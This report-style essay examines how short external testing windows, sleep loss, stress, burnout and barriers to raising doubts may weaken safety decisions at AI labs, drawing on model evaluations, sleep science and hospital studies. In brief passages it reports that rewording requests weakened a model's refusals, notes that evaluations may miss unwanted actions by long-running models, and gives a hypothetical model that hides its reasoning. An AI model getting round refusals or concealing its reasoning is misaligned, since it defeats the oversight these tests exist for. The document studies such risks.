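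Automation works well when the problem is too few test runs. A lab that can run 3,000 tests overnight doesn't need a week to look for a one-in-a-thousand fault. Automation works less well if the tests resemble one another or if the hard part is interpreting the results. The experts' deep dives help with interpretation, but they take people's time, which the testers said they lacked.

The Financial Times also reported that OpenAI had tested checkpoints, intermediate versions of a model, while development continued. A former technical employee called this bad practice, and OpenAI said that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models. Testing a checkpoint gives testers more days, but the results remain useful only if later changes don't affect the behaviour being tested. Those changes could make a fault more frequent, from 1 run in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000, without anyone noticing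 in ordinary use.

The contrast between six months and a few days may also exaggerate the change, because six months could be the length of GPT-4's whole testing programme, while "days" could be the time particular testers had with o3. Both reports concern models that OpenAI has since replaced, and neither covers how long OpenAI now spends on a release.

### Testing time in 2026

Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, told NPR that outside testers still frequently get just 10 to 14 days' notice before a public release. He expects the shortage of time to get worse. The complaints about tight schedules at the UK's testing institute fit this pattern.

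SecureBio is a non-profit that tests what models can do in biology. OpenAI agreed to give it five business days to test GPT-6 Astra, which the company began releasing in September 2026. SecureBio narrowed its assessment to fit that time, but then got only four days. It follows AEF-1, a standard for outside evaluations under which at least 20 business days are often necessary.

For its earlier work on GPT-5.5, SecureBio had access to two versions of the model from 2 to 9 April 2026. Three of its experts spent about 22 hours in total questioning them by hand, or roughly one working day each. They found that the model usually refused dangerous requests, but rewording a request could weaken its refusals. SecureBio did not systematically test the safeguards against deliberate attempts to get round them, and said it was uncertain whether a highly motivated user could succeed. More time might have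 reduced that uncertainty, although SecureBio did not blame the omission on the schedule.

Some testers have had more time. METR, a non-profit that measures how well AI models carry out long tasks, received access to GPT-5 four weeks before its release in 2025, some months after the Financial Times report. METR and SecureBio are different organisations that ran different tests, so their figures don't establish that access has shrunk. The figures also cover only outside testers, and OpenAI's own staff can start earlier and continue for longer.

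OpenAI called the testing before the general release of GPT-5.6 its "most extensive evaluation period yet", though "extensive" could refer to the number of tests rather than the number of days. OpenAI used automated benchmarks and expert assessments to evaluate Astra's cybersecurity abilities.

Releasing a model in stages can give testers more time. At the US government's request, OpenAI first released GPT-5.6 to a small group of trusted partners, and it said it would continue testing during this preview. After the preview began, SecureBio tested the safeguards of GPT-5.6 Sol, the flagship version. The model refused 66% of high-risk biology prompts, whereas the best models refuse more than 90%, according to SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*. With a limited release, fewer people can exploit such a weakness while testers look for it, but those people still have the model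 before the test results are known.

Labs also use new models before customers do. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, Anthropic introduced a 24-hour alignment review of Claude Mythos Preview before wider use of the model inside the company. An alignment review checks whether a model acts as its developers intend. OpenAI says it has an alignment evaluation that can block internal use of Astra and similar models. These checks give staff a set time to examine a model before they rely on it. But a day is a short time to review a model that may work on one problem for longer than that. OpenAI has warned that evaluations designed for shorter tasks may miss unwanted actions by models that work for long periods.

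When time is short, testers can still choose their tests well. A paper by the French testing institute INESIA, summarised by UK AISI, recommends that evaluators with limited resources first work out which decision a test is meant to inform. Testers can also disclose how little time they had. Under AEF-1, SecureBio publishes how long it had access and, if that was too short, how this probably affected its judgement of the risk. A lab's managers can then see that testers who found nothing had searched for only four days.

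More time would require changes by the labs or lawmakers. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the AI Futures Project, told NPR that the companies hold all the bargaining power, and he wants laws that set how extensive outside evaluations must be. In September 2026, OpenAI said it would let outside groups test models during training as well as just before launch, but it had not named a partner or set any terms of access (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI will let outside groups test its models during training*).

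Another proposal, from *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026), is a compulsory wait. A lab would register each new version of a model with an auditor and then use it only for safety testing for a fixed number of days. The wait would start at 10 days and might rise to 90, because more capable models can have problems that take longer to find. An auditor could allow an exception in an emergency. A fixed wait would stop a launch date from shortening the testing period, but it wouldn't supply the testers or make anyone act on their findings. Ten calendar days is also much shorter than the 20 business days in AEF-1, and *Toward Consistent Auditing of AI* describes a scheme in which even the most basic audit of an AI company takes a few weeks.

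## Long hours and lost sleep

A team with a fixed launch date can gain time by working longer hours. TechSpot describes sprints with 90-hour weeks, which leave 78 hours outside work. Someone who sleeps eight hours a night then has about three hours a day for meals, travel, family and everything else. If those things take five hours a day, about six hours a night are left for sleep. A 70-hour week leaves room for eight hours' sleep and six hours a day for the rest.

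Nobody appears to have published measurements of how much AI lab staff sleep or how sleep affects their decisions, so the evidence comes from sleep laboratories, students, hospitals and factories.

### One missed night

Sleep loss affects some kinds of thinking much more than others. In *A Meta-Analysis of the Impact of Short-Term Sleep Deprivation on Cognitive Variables*, Lim and Dinges pooled 70 articles about people who had gone without sleep for up to 48 hours and sorted 147 tests into six categories, from simple attention to reasoning. The largest effect, 0.78 standard deviations, was on lapses in simple attention, such as failing to react to a signal in time. The smallest, 0.13, was on accuracy in reasoning and could be due to chance.

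Lapses seem to happen because the brain's systems for staying awake and falling asleep compete from moment to moment. A tired person can therefore respond normally for a while and then miss something obvious. An engineer who has been up all night might solve a well-defined problem almost as well as usual but overlook an odd value while watching a long training run.

The results for working memory, which holds information in mind while a person uses it, are less consistent. In *Acute Sleep Restriction Has Differential Effects on Components of Attention*, one night with three hours in bed impaired working memory and the ability to filter out distractions, but not the ability to switch between tasks. In *Acute sleep deprivation disrupts emotion, cognition, inflammation, and cortisol*, people reacted more slowly after losing sleep (316 milliseconds instead of 286) but did no worse on a standard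 working-memory test.

The small effect of sleep loss on reasoning may also be misleading, because reasoning tests typically supply all the information at once, whereas someone deciding whether to stop a training run has to revise their view as results arrive. Psychologists study this kind of revision with a gambling task in which players draw cards from several decks and learn from wins and losses which decks pay off in the long run. According to *Temporary amnesia from sleep loss*, sleep-deprived players are worse at learning to choose the good decks, even though most studies of logical reasoning find minimal effects.

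Tired people may find bad news especially hard to use. *Sleep deprivation alters utilization of negative feedback in risky decision-making* reports that people made poorer use of negative feedback after as little as eight hours of sleep deprivation. A warning sign from a model is also negative feedback, but it is usually slower and more ambiguous than losing money in a card task, so the effect on lab decisions could be larger or smaller.

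### Programmers who stayed up all night

The experiment closest to work in an AI lab used student programmers. In *Need for Sleep* (2018), Fucci, Scanniello and colleagues recruited 45 final-year computer science students in Italy. Of these, 23 agreed to stay awake the night before the task and 22 slept. At nine in the morning, they all had 90 minutes to write a small program that turns English into Pig Latin, with instructions to write a test for each piece of code before the code itself.

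The researchers then ran 13 hidden checks on each program. Programs by students who had slept passed 29% of the checks on average, compared with 14% for the sleepless students, a difference of about two checks. The sleepless students also did less work and followed the test-first method less often, but neither difference met the strict threshold the researchers had set to account for making three comparisons.

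The students chose their own groups, since the university could not make anyone miss a night's sleep. Those who volunteered to stay awake may have differed from the others, although the two groups had similar grades. Some of the volunteers may not have been very short of sleep, since eight of the 23 did better on at least one measure of alertness that morning than they had when rested. The researchers left these eight out of the main comparison, but including them hardly changed the result.

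The students were also novices working alone on a toy program, so the findings may not apply to experienced engineers whose colleagues review their code. The experiment measured whether students could write correct code, not whether they could tell that a result was suspicious or that a release should wait.

One of the sleepless students said they had doubted code they would otherwise have understood. People tend to notice that they are impaired after a whole night awake, but they seem to be much less aware of it after several weeks of short nights.

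### Weeks of short nights

*Impact of one night of sleep restriction on sleepiness and cognitive function* (2024) describes the harm from repeated short nights as well established, but calls earlier evidence on the harm from a single short night equivocal.

In the best-known experiment on repeated short nights, described in *Sleep debt* (2003), Van Dongen, Rogers and Dinges kept healthy adults in a laboratory for 20 days. After three nights with eight hours in bed, participants were randomly assigned to four hours in bed (13 people), six hours (13) or eight hours (nine) for the next 14 nights. Every two hours during the day, they took a set of tests that included ten minutes of pressing a button whenever a signal appeared. Any response slower than half a second counted as a lapse.

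Lapses increased steadily in the four-hour and six-hour groups and changed little in the eight-hour group. *Behavioral and Physiological Consequences of Sleep Restriction* (Banks and Dinges, 2007) reports that by the seventh day, the six-hour group averaged 54 lapses over the day's nine tests and the four-hour group averaged 70.

The researchers compared these results with those of 13 other people who had stayed awake for three nights. After two weeks, the six-hour group did about as badly on attention and working memory as people who had missed one night of sleep, and the four-hour group did about as badly as people who had missed two. Soon's *What Do Two Weeks of Six-Hour Nights Do to Performance?* (2026) points out that people mix up the two groups when they claim that six-hour nights are as bad as two nights without sleep.

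The participants felt much less sleepy than these results would suggest. Three days without sleep raised their ratings on a standard sleepiness scale by more than two points, while two weeks of short nights raised them by only about one. The four-hour group rated themselves about as sleepy as the six-hour group, despite having more lapses. Participants rated how sleepy they felt rather than how well they thought they were performing, so the experiment only suggests that they overestimated their performance. But it gives a lab good reason not to rely on staff to say when they are too tired to decide. An engineer might hand over a decision after an all-nighter but not in the third week of a sprint, when their attention could be just as poor.

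The group names refer to time in bed. The six-hour group slept for about five and a half hours and the eight-hour group for just under seven, so someone who sleeps six hours a night falls between them. The participants were healthy people aged 21 to 38 who had no caffeine and no work to do. Coffee and an interesting problem might make an engineer more alert, while a stressful job might worsen the effects of short sleep.

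Another laboratory ran a similar experiment and found a different pattern. In *Patterns of performance degradation and restoration during sleep restriction and subsequent recovery* (2003), 66 people spent three, five, seven or nine hours a night in bed for a week. The three-hour group's performance got steadily worse. The five-hour and seven-hour groups, according to Soon, got worse at first and then levelled off. So it is unclear whether someone on moderately short sleep keeps declining through a long sprint or settles at a lower level.

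Recovery from lost sleep takes longer than many people expect. Banks, Van Dongen and colleagues gave 142 people four hours in bed for five nights, then one recovery night of zero to ten hours in bed. Even those given ten hours were less attentive and more tired than normal afterwards. If a sprint ends on Friday and the team has Saturday off, a release meeting on Sunday may be too early.

In everyday life, the effects of short sleep can be small. Fucci and colleagues cite a study that matched sleep data from wearable devices with the typing and clicking of more than 31,000 users of Microsoft products. People reacted up to 4% more slowly after a night of less than six hours, and took up to six days to recover from two such nights in a row. A 4% slowdown would hardly matter to someone reading a test report, though the study did not measure whether people understood what they read.

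Sleep loss also affects some people much more than others. *Systematic interindividual differences in neurobehavioral impairment from sleep loss* (Van Dongen, Baynard and colleagues, 2004) found that these differences are stable, like a trait. AI labs may attract or keep people who cope unusually well with little sleep, in which case the average effect of sleep loss would overstate the harm there. But people who feel that they cope well do not necessarily do so.

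### Why shorter shifts did not always help in hospitals

Hospitals have tested different working hours on staff doing work where mistakes can harm patients. *Effect of Reducing Interns' Work Hours on Serious Medical Errors in Intensive Care Units* (Landrigan et al., 2004) compared two schedules for newly qualified doctors at a Boston hospital. On the traditional schedule, every other shift lasted 24 hours or more, and the new schedule eliminated these shifts. The doctors made 136 serious errors per 1,000 patient-days on the traditional schedule and 100 on the new one.

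In two later trials, patients did about as well under flexible rules that allowed longer shifts as under standard limits on shift length. Both trials kept an average limit of 80 hours a week for everyone. In FIRST, a trial of 117 surgical training programmes, Bilimoria and colleagues (2016) found that 9.1% of patients died or had serious complications under the flexible rules and 9.0% under the standard ones. In iCOMPARE, a trial of 63 internal medicine programmes, Silber and colleagues (2019) found that the flexible rules did not raise deaths within 30 days by more than a margin fixed in advance.

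The ROSTERS trial, conducted in six children's intensive care units, found the opposite of the Boston result. Doctors in training made 97 serious errors per 1,000 patient-days when no shift lasted longer than 16 hours, compared with 79 when they worked shifts of 24 hours or more (Landrigan and colleagues, 2020, *Effect on Patient Safety of a Resident Physician Schedule without 24-Hour Shifts*).

Workload explains much of this disagreement. In Boston, four doctors shared work that three had done before. In ROSTERS, each doctor looked after an average of 8.8 patients under the shorter shifts, compared with 6.7 under the longer ones. After the researchers adjusted for patients per doctor, the shorter shifts were no longer associated with more errors. This was a secondary analysis, and results varied between hospitals, with more errors at three, about the same number at two and fewer at one.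 Still, the analysis suggests that a better-rested doctor with a third more patients may be no safer.

The schedules also differed in how much sleep they added. In Boston, the new schedule cut the working week from 85 to 65 hours, and doctors slept almost six hours more per week, according to a companion study by Lockley and colleagues (2004). In iCOMPARE, doctors under the standard rules slept only about ten minutes more per day than those under the flexible rules (Basner and colleagues, 2019), so the trial provides little evidence about the effects of more sleep.

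Shorter shifts also mean more handovers, in which one doctor passes a patient to another and may leave something out. In FIRST, 46% of trainee surgeons under the standard rules reported handing over patients with unresolved problems, compared with 32% under the flexible rules. The choice of outcome matters too, because nurses and senior doctors can often prevent deaths or complications after a junior doctor makes a mistake. Researchers looked for individual errors in Boston and ROSTERS, but relied on deaths or complications in FIRST and iCOMPARE.

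An AI lab that capped hours without changing anything else could repeat the problem in ROSTERS. If 12 people each work 80 hours in the last week before a release, a 60-hour cap would cut the total from 960 hours to 720. The team would then have to work a third faster, drop a quarter of its tests, delay the release or find four more people. Working faster would add time pressure, and adding people would mean more handovers to people who know the model less well. A cap is more likely to improve decisions if the lab also reduces the work or delays the release.

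### What the extra hours produce

The calculation above assumes that every hour is equally productive, which is probably wrong for very long weeks. In *The Productivity of Working Hours* (2015), the economist John Pencavel analysed First World War records of British munitions workers, most of them women. Output rose in proportion to hours up to just under 50 hours a week. Beyond that, each extra hour added less, and workers produced little more in 70 hours than in 56.

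If output is the same after 70 hours as after 56, the last 14 hours have added nothing and average output per hour has fallen by 20%. If the same were true of the 12 people at the AI lab, cutting their week from 80 hours to 60 would reduce their output very little, and they might not need four more colleagues.

But making shells is repetitive physical work, and its output is easy to count. Researchers may become unproductive after fewer hours, because their work takes more concentration, or after more hours, because they can switch between hard and easy tasks. Pencavel also used factory records rather than a randomised trial. And people at labs work their longest weeks during short sprints, when even an inefficient hour may seem worthwhile if it gets a test finished before the launch.

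If a tired worker makes no more shells in the last hour of a shift, the factory has wasted an hour's wages. An extra hour spent on safety decisions can also do harm, because a tired engineer may wrongly decide that an ambiguous test result is harmless. The team would then have been better off leaving the question until morning.

### Daytime decisions made by teams

Laboratory results on attention probably overstate the danger of lost sleep for many important decisions at AI labs. These decisions take hours or days, so people have time to notice their own slips, unlike a driver whose attention lapses for half a second. Slower learning from bad results seems more relevant, because a second look helps only if people are willing to change their minds. In *Sleep restriction increases reward sensitivity during sequential updating*, people who had slept too little for several nights seemed to chase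 immediate rewards and put less effort into combining feedback over time, though the researchers offer this only as a possible explanation. At an AI lab, this could mean giving too much weight to the latest encouraging result.

Alertness also depends on the time of day. The body clock's push to stay awake is strongest in the early evening and weakest in the early morning, according to Van Dongen and Dinges (2005). A tired team may feel alert at a release meeting at six in the evening. An engineer responding to a security alert at four in the morning is more like a doctor on a night shift, so the hospital evidence applies more directly.

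Colleagues can catch one another's mistakes, but a sprint tires all of them at once. Suppose, with invented figures, that a rested engineer has a 10% chance of missing a warning sign and a tired one has a 20% chance. If three people check independently, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.1% when they are rested and 0.8% when they are tired. That is an eightfold increase, though still far below the 10% chance for one rested person. Real checks are rarely independent, because people often read the same summary or defer to the first person who speaks.

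Lost sleep may also make it harder for team members to talk to each other. *Effects of sleep deprivation on performance* (1996), which pooled 19 studies, found that sleep loss affected mood more than thinking or movement. Colleagues may hesitate to bring a doubtful result to someone who is exhausted and irritable.

Throughout a sprint, a lab could keep two or three people who know the model well on ordinary hours and have them review the evidence before a release. They would be rested and would not need a handover. The team would lose their extra hours, but the loss would be small if those hours are as unproductive as the munitions workers' were.

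## Stress, burnout and moral distress

Someone who has slept well can still decide badly under strain. A test that fails an hour before a release meeting causes acute stress, which soon passes. Months of heavy work can cause burnout, a lasting state of exhaustion, detachment from the job and reduced effectiveness. An engineer who believes that a model is dangerous but can't change the plan may suffer moral distress, even with a light workload. The research on all three comes almost entirely from psychology experiments, hospitals and companies outside AI.

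### Acute stress

Experimenters study acute stress by making people, for example, give a speech in front of judges or hold a hand in ice-cold water. *The effects of acute stress on core executive functions* (Shields, Sazma and Yonelinas, 2016) pooled 51 such studies with 2,486 participants. It examined working memory, the ability to switch between rules, and inhibition, which means holding back an action or ignoring a distraction.

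Stress lowered working memory by an average of 0.20 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen stressed person would do worse than an unstressed one about 56% of the time, where 50% would mean no effect. When a task pushed memory close to its limit, the effect was 0.30 standard deviations, but on easier tasks it was only 0.05 and could be due to chance. An engineer comparing logs from several versions of a model is probably closer to that limit than one reading a single chart.

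Stress also made people worse at switching between rules, by 0.30 standard deviations, though this figure comes from only six studies with 280 people. In a common test of this ability, participants sort cards by a rule that changes during the task, and some keep using the old rule after it has stopped working. Similarly, if bugs in the testing software caused an AI lab's last nine strange results but the model caused the tenth, an engineer under stress may take longer to stop blaming the software.

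On tests of inhibition, stressed people were worse at ignoring distracting information, by 0.21 standard deviations, but better at holding back a habitual action, by 0.30. The second result does not show that stress makes engineers better at stopping a training run, because the tests typically involve not pressing a button when a signal appears, which takes a fraction of a second and does not risk upsetting anyone.

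Psychologists also disagree about how to classify these tests. Dang (2017) argued that Shields and colleagues had put several tests in the wrong group, so their conclusion about inhibition might be misleading. Shields (2017) replied that the groups followed earlier research and that Dang's alternative had little support.

The most common explanation for all these effects is that stress directs people's limited attention towards its source. If so, an engineer worried about a model's behaviour may examine it more closely, while one worried about missing the launch may think mainly about the launch. But the theory also predicts that stressed people should be good at ignoring distractions, and they were worse at it. Shields and colleagues conclude that stress makes people react more to whatever stands out. An urgent message from a manager would stand out more than a slightly odd number in a table.

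These averages may understate the effect. Studies that did more to exclude other influences, such as illness and medication, found larger effects, and the best-controlled studies suggest an effect of about 0.52 for demanding memory tasks. Every study used a single short stressor, because stressing volunteers for months would be difficult and possibly unethical. The weeks before a launch combine repeated alarms with constant worry, and these experiments don't show how the two interact.

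Worse memory does not always lead to worse decisions. *Effects of Stress on Decisions Under Uncertainty* (Starcke and Brand, 2016) pooled 32 datasets and found that stressed people took more risks, pursued rewards more and made slightly worse decisions, with an effect of 0.17 standard deviations. The effect was 0.26 in tasks where chasing rewards was a poor strategy and 0.01 in the others. Pooled results from 11 studies show no clear effect of acute stress on whether people prefer a small sum now to a larger one later. In some experiments, stress has improved decisions.

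A later experiment, *Making decisions immediately post-stress*, found that people took fewer risks after stress. The safe option always paid out, while the risky one required participants to choose between chances of 10%, 25% and 50%, so the safe option also took less thought. The result fits the proposal by Yu (2016), in *Stress potentiates decision biases*, that people under stress replace slow deliberation with quick rules of thumb. If Yu is right, stress makes people favour whichever option takes less effort, whether or not it is risky. At an AI lab, letting a run continue usually takes no effort, while pausing it means writing an explanation and persuading colleagues. Stress would then make people more likely to let the run continue, but nobody seems to have tested this on engineers.

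### How groups respond to a threat

In 1981, Barry Staw, Lance Sandelands and Jane Dutton proposed the threat-rigidity thesis, which holds that people in an organisation under threat consider less information, concentrate control among fewer people and fall back on what they already know how to do. A threat here is an event that people expect to harm their vital interests. Amabile and Conti (1999) applied this definition to a company that was cutting jobs.

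According to Psych Safety's *Threat Rigidity Effects in Organizational Behavior*, a summary of the 1981 paper, people often forget that the thesis predicts two different group responses to threat. If the threat comes from outside and the group expects to win, members support their leaders and play down dissenting views. If members blame the group's own failings or expect to lose, the group becomes less united, its leaders lose influence and people start to disagree openly. At an AI lab, staff might therefore be less likely to voice doubts about a release after a rival's launch, and more likely to do so after a serious failure of the lab's own security.

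Staw and his co-authors did not regard rigidity as always harmful. When conditions change only a little, a response that worked before may well work again. Rigidity does the most damage when conditions have changed so much that past experience no longer applies. A lab might be able to use this by rehearsing how to pause a run until pausing becomes a habit. If its engineers have practised only getting models out on time, they will probably fall back on that.

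The original paper based its argument on existing research, and much of its evidence on individuals dated from the 1940s and 1950s. Later tests have given mixed results. In one experiment, 27 three-person teams worked on a complex planning problem. Some believed that the oxygen level in the room might fall, though it never did. Those teams considered less information, their members discussed less and helped one another less, and their leaders were more controlling. This is close to what the thesis predicts, though fear of losing customers is very different from fear of a physical threat like this one.

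In 1991, Driskell and Salas tested a rival idea, that stress makes both high- and low-status people more open to information from others. According to a short summary by the Simons Center (2012), leaders and members did become more receptive. So a leader under stress might take more control in one situation and listen more carefully in another.

In 2005, Clark Gilbert argued that managers who see a major change in their industry as a threat invest more in responding to it but become more rigid in how they work. Lorenz Graf-Vlachy and his co-authors re-examined this idea through case studies of companies in German bookselling and European mobile telecoms. ESCP's *Overcoming organizational inertia when a paradigm change is necessary* reports that the cases only partly supported it. Managers who expected a loss changed their investments only if they felt they had moderate control over events,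 and managers who expected a gain sometimes changed theirs too. Managers at an AI lab who felt threatened by a rival might similarly spend more on safety tests but keep running and interpreting them as before.

The threat-rigidity thesis is popular but less well tested. In *Old Habits Die Hard*, DeBode, Mazzei and colleagues (2025) reviewed more than four decades of research and found that scholars had often strayed from the thesis's core arguments and done little to develop it. It remains unclear which kinds of threat make organisations rigid and under what conditions. The thesis is a reasonable source of questions to ask about an AI lab, but nobody could use it to predict how a particular release team will behave.

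### Burnout and mistakes

The job demands-resources model is one of the main explanations of burnout. Demands are the parts of a job that take sustained effort, such as a heavy workload, shift work or difficult customers. Resources, such as a say in how they work, support from colleagues and useful feedback, help people meet those demands or make the job worth doing.

*The job demands-resources model of burnout* (Demerouti, Bakker and colleagues, 2001) tested the model on 374 people in human services, industry and transport. High demands were linked mainly to exhaustion, and a lack of resources was linked mainly to disengagement. The pattern also held when outside observers rated the working conditions, so it isn't only a result of unhappy people describing their jobs more harshly. But because the study measured everything at about the same time, it can't show that poor conditions caused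 the burnout.

In later versions of the model, resources soften the effect of demands, so two AI labs with the same 70-hour weeks could have different amounts of burnout. The Meta workers who felt "drafted" into AI teams lacked one such resource, a say in their work. Exhaustion and disengagement might also affect judgement differently. An exhausted engineer may lack the energy to work out why a result looks odd, whereas a disengaged one may notice that it is odd but not bother to pursue it.

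People with severe burnout do worse on tests of thinking. *Cognitive function in clinical burnout* (Gavelin et al., 2022) pooled 17 studies that compared 730 patients with 649 healthy people. The patients scored 0.43 standard deviations lower on attention and speed, 0.39 lower on planning and control, and 0.36 lower on working memory. Their general knowledge and vocabulary were no worse. This suggests that an engineer with burnout could still sound like an expert in a meeting while being slower to connect two pieces of evidence. These patients had been diagnosed, though, and many people who call themselves burnt out are still at work and probably less impaired.

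The research on mistakes comes largely from medicine. *Association Between Physician Burnout and Patient Safety, Professionalism, and Patient Satisfaction* (Panagioti et al., 2018) pooled 47 studies of more than 42,000 doctors. Doctors with burnout had roughly twice the odds of being involved in a patient safety incident. For example, if 10% of doctors without burnout were involved in an incident, about 18% of those with burnout would be.

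The link between burnout and incidents was significantly stronger when doctors reported their own incidents than when the counts came from hospital records or other independent sources. Self-reports could create a link where none exists. Suppose a group of doctors with burnout and a group without it each make ten mistakes, but the first group remembers and admits six while the second remembers and admits three. Burnout would then seem to double the error rate even though it had no effect. A conscientious doctor who is already distressed may also count a bad outcome as a personal mistake when nobody could have prevented it.

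Independent checks for errors can give very different results. In *Rates of medication errors among depressed and burnt out residents* (2008), Fahrenkopf and colleagues followed 123 trainee doctors at three US children's hospitals and looked for medication errors themselves. About three quarters of the trainees met the criteria for burnout, but they made errors at a similar rate to the rest. The fifth who were depressed made errors at about six times the rate of those who were not. The researchers found only 45 errors, so neither comparison is precise. Still, the study suggests that some of the harm people blame on burnout may come from depression, which often accompanies it. It covered only medication errors, which pharmacists and nurses can check against a written order. Burnout might have more effect on less routine work, such as judging whether a strange result is dangerous.

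The wider literature probably exaggerates the effect as well. In *Evidence Relating Health Care Provider Burnout and Quality of Care* (2019), Tawfik and colleagues examined 114 comparisons between burnout and the quality of care. Burnout was associated with worse care in 58 and better care in six, and the other 50 showed no significant link. More studies reported significant results than expected given their sample sizes, which suggests that researchers or journals left out some nonsignificant results.

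Mistakes can also cause burnout. West and colleagues (2006), in *Association of Perceived Medical Errors With Resident Distress and Empathy*, surveyed 184 trainee doctors at the Mayo Clinic every three months. Those who reported a major error had more burnout afterwards, and those with more burnout were more likely to report an error in the next three months. Errors and burnout may therefore each make the other more likely, although this study also relied on doctors reporting their own errors.

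Suppose an AI lab surveys its staff after a serious incident and finds that the engineers who overlooked the warning are the most distressed. Their distress may have caused the oversight or resulted from it. The lab could tell which only if it had also asked about distress before the incident.

### Believing that the work is dangerous

The philosopher Andrew Jameton introduced the term "moral distress" in 1984, in writing about nurses. Moral distress differs from ordinary worry because the person feels partly responsible. A general fear of AI may make an engineer anxious, but having to sign off on tests they consider inadequate gives them a reason for moral distress.

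Some accounts from people who work on AI come close to moral distress. According to SBS's summary of a Financial Times report, a former researcher at the UK's testing institute felt there was something reckless in how companies release the technology and worried constantly about whether anything could stop it. Researchers also feared that companies were putting AI into energy networks and war zones without enough safeguards. Mrinank Sharma, a safety researcher who left Anthropic in February 2026, wrote to colleagues that he had repeatedly seen how hard it was to act on one's values.

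No study appears to have measured moral distress among people who work on AI safety, or compared it with the quality of their decisions. Any claim about how it affects judgement inside AI labs is therefore a hypothesis, and the effect could plausibly be good or bad.

Fear might make people more vigilant. Someone who thinks that a model could help build a weapon has a strong reason to read every test result twice. Under the rule for pausing, they give more weight to a missed danger, so they would pause at a lower probability of trouble. This is an improvement if colleagues have been underestimating the harm. But colleagues may stop paying attention to a tester who raises an alarm over every odd result, and a tester who looks too hard for one feared danger may overlook another.

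Moral distress could also lead people to withdraw. If an engineer has objected to three releases and each went ahead unchanged, a fourth objection may seem pointless. They might still run the tests and record the results accurately but stop arguing about what the results mean. To colleagues, this would look much like agreement, or like the detachment that comes with burnout.

The most cautious people may also leave. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and warned that his former employer and OpenAI were gambling with people's lives. In *Moral Distress Among Healthcare Professionals*, Whitehead and colleagues (2015) surveyed staff across one US health system and found that those with more moral distress were more likely to have considered leaving, although a survey can't show that distress caused this.

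A few departures can change who reviews a model. Suppose, with invented figures, that a lab has ten reviewers, four of them unusually cautious, and picks three at random for each release. The chance that at least one of the three is cautious is 83%. If two of the cautious reviewers leave and the lab replaces them with less cautious people, the chance falls to 53%, even though the remaining reviewers have the same views and the lab has the same rules. The lab may not notice the difference, because its reviews will now run more smoothly.

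Whether these departures make decisions worse depends on whether the people who left were right about the danger. Even if they were often wrong, their former colleagues have fewer people to argue with, and an argument can expose weak reasoning on either side. However, those who left may do more good elsewhere, for instance at a testing institute or as public critics.

### When pressure helps

Many people do some of their best work under pressure, and researchers have tried to explain why by dividing sources of stress into two kinds. Challenge stressors, such as a heavy workload or a lot of responsibility, are demanding but offer a chance to learn or achieve something. Hindrance stressors, such as office politics, red tape and unclear instructions, only get in the way.

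In *A Meta-Analytic Test of the Challenge Stressor–Hindrance Stressor Framework*, LePine, Podsakoff and LePine (2005) found that challenge stressors, such as difficult work, and hindrance stressors, such as unclear responsibilities, were both associated with more strain. People with more hindrance stressors were also less motivated and performed worse, whereas those with more challenge stressors were more motivated and, on balance, performed better. An AI lab might therefore improve its work by clarifying who decides what, without making the problems easier.

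The distinction between challenge and hindrance stressors gives weaker support for long hours or tight deadlines than it seems to. Researchers often measure job performance by asking supervisors, who can see whether an engineer has finished the work but rarely know about a warning the engineer overlooked. A highly motivated engineer could get an excellent review despite being so eager to finish that they don't question a good result. Mazzola and Disselhorst (2019), in *Should we be "challenging" employees?*, re-examined the evidence and were sceptical that employers should add challenge stressors, partly because of the strain that comes with them.

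The same task can also feel like a challenge to one person and a threat to another. In three studies of groups that disagreed about a task, people who felt threatened held on to their first opinions more, and processed information in a more biased way, than people who felt challenged. People are more likely to see a problem as a challenge when they have enough time and help to solve it, and a manager can't produce that response just by calling a deadline exciting. The resources in the job demands-resources model may therefore matter here too.

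Managers sometimes defend pressure by arguing that performance follows an inverted U, rising with stress up to a peak and then falling. This is usually called the Yerkes–Dodson law, after an experiment Robert Yerkes and John Dodson published in 1908. They taught mice to choose a white box over a black one by giving them an electric shock when they chose the black one. The mice learned fastest with a medium shock when the boxes were hard to tell apart, but when the difference was obvious, they learned faster as the shocks got stronger.

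The experiment used only a few dozen mice and measured how quickly they learned, so it is weak evidence of how well people do their jobs. Few of the software-engineering studies of time pressure found a curve of this shape. The curve is also hard to disprove unless someone specifies in advance where the peak is, since a team that does badly could have had either too much stress or too little. Even if the mice were a good guide to engineers, they learned harder tasks best with weaker shocks. That would be a reason to take pressure off people who interpret ambiguous warnings, even if pressure helps those doing routine work.

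## Whether people can raise doubts and be heard

Even a rested, calm engineer who correctly spots a problem still has to tell someone who can act on it. In a large AI lab, that person may be several teams away, and the concern can get lost as people pass it along. Outsiders know how AI labs handle such concerns mostly from public disputes. The surveys and experiments come from other workplaces, mainly factories, software companies and hospitals.

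### From a doubt to a decision

An engineer reading the records of an evaluation might see that the model stopped writing out its reasoning just before it solved some of the hardest tasks. For this to affect the model's release, she has to judge it worth raising, tell someone, make them understand it, and get a response from a person with the power to act.

People can miss a problem because nobody has all the facts. The engineer may know that the reasoning disappeared, while a colleague on another team knows that last week's change to the model's design could cause that. Neither fact looks alarming without the other. The lab's records won't show that people missed the problem, because nobody had a doubt to write down.

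If she does notice, she may assume that the specialists already know, or wait for more evidence. She may also consider what speaking up would cost her. Let *p* be the probability that her doubt is right, *B* the harm the lab would avoid by acting on it, *q* the chance that speaking up changes the decision, and *C* the cost to her in time, embarrassment or risk to her career. On this simple account, she speaks up if

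*p* × *q* × *B* > *C*,

which rearranges to

*p* > *C* / (*q* × *B*).

Suppose *B* is 1,000, *C* is 1 and *q* is 10%. She would then raise any doubt with more than a 1% chance of being right. If she has just seen a colleague punished for objecting, and her estimate of *C* rises to 5, the threshold rises to 5%. It also rises to 5% if her manager has ignored her earlier doubts and she now puts *q* at 2%. If both have happened, it rises to 25%. The numbers are invented, but they show why a lab that punishes nobody can still hear very little from its staff.

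Software work gives people regular chances to speak up, but many of them are public. Santana, Monte and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological Safety in Software Workplaces*, point out that code reviews can involve intense scrutiny, and that the comments often remain visible in the project's history. An engineer who fears looking foolish can send a private message instead, but then only one other person knows about the problem.

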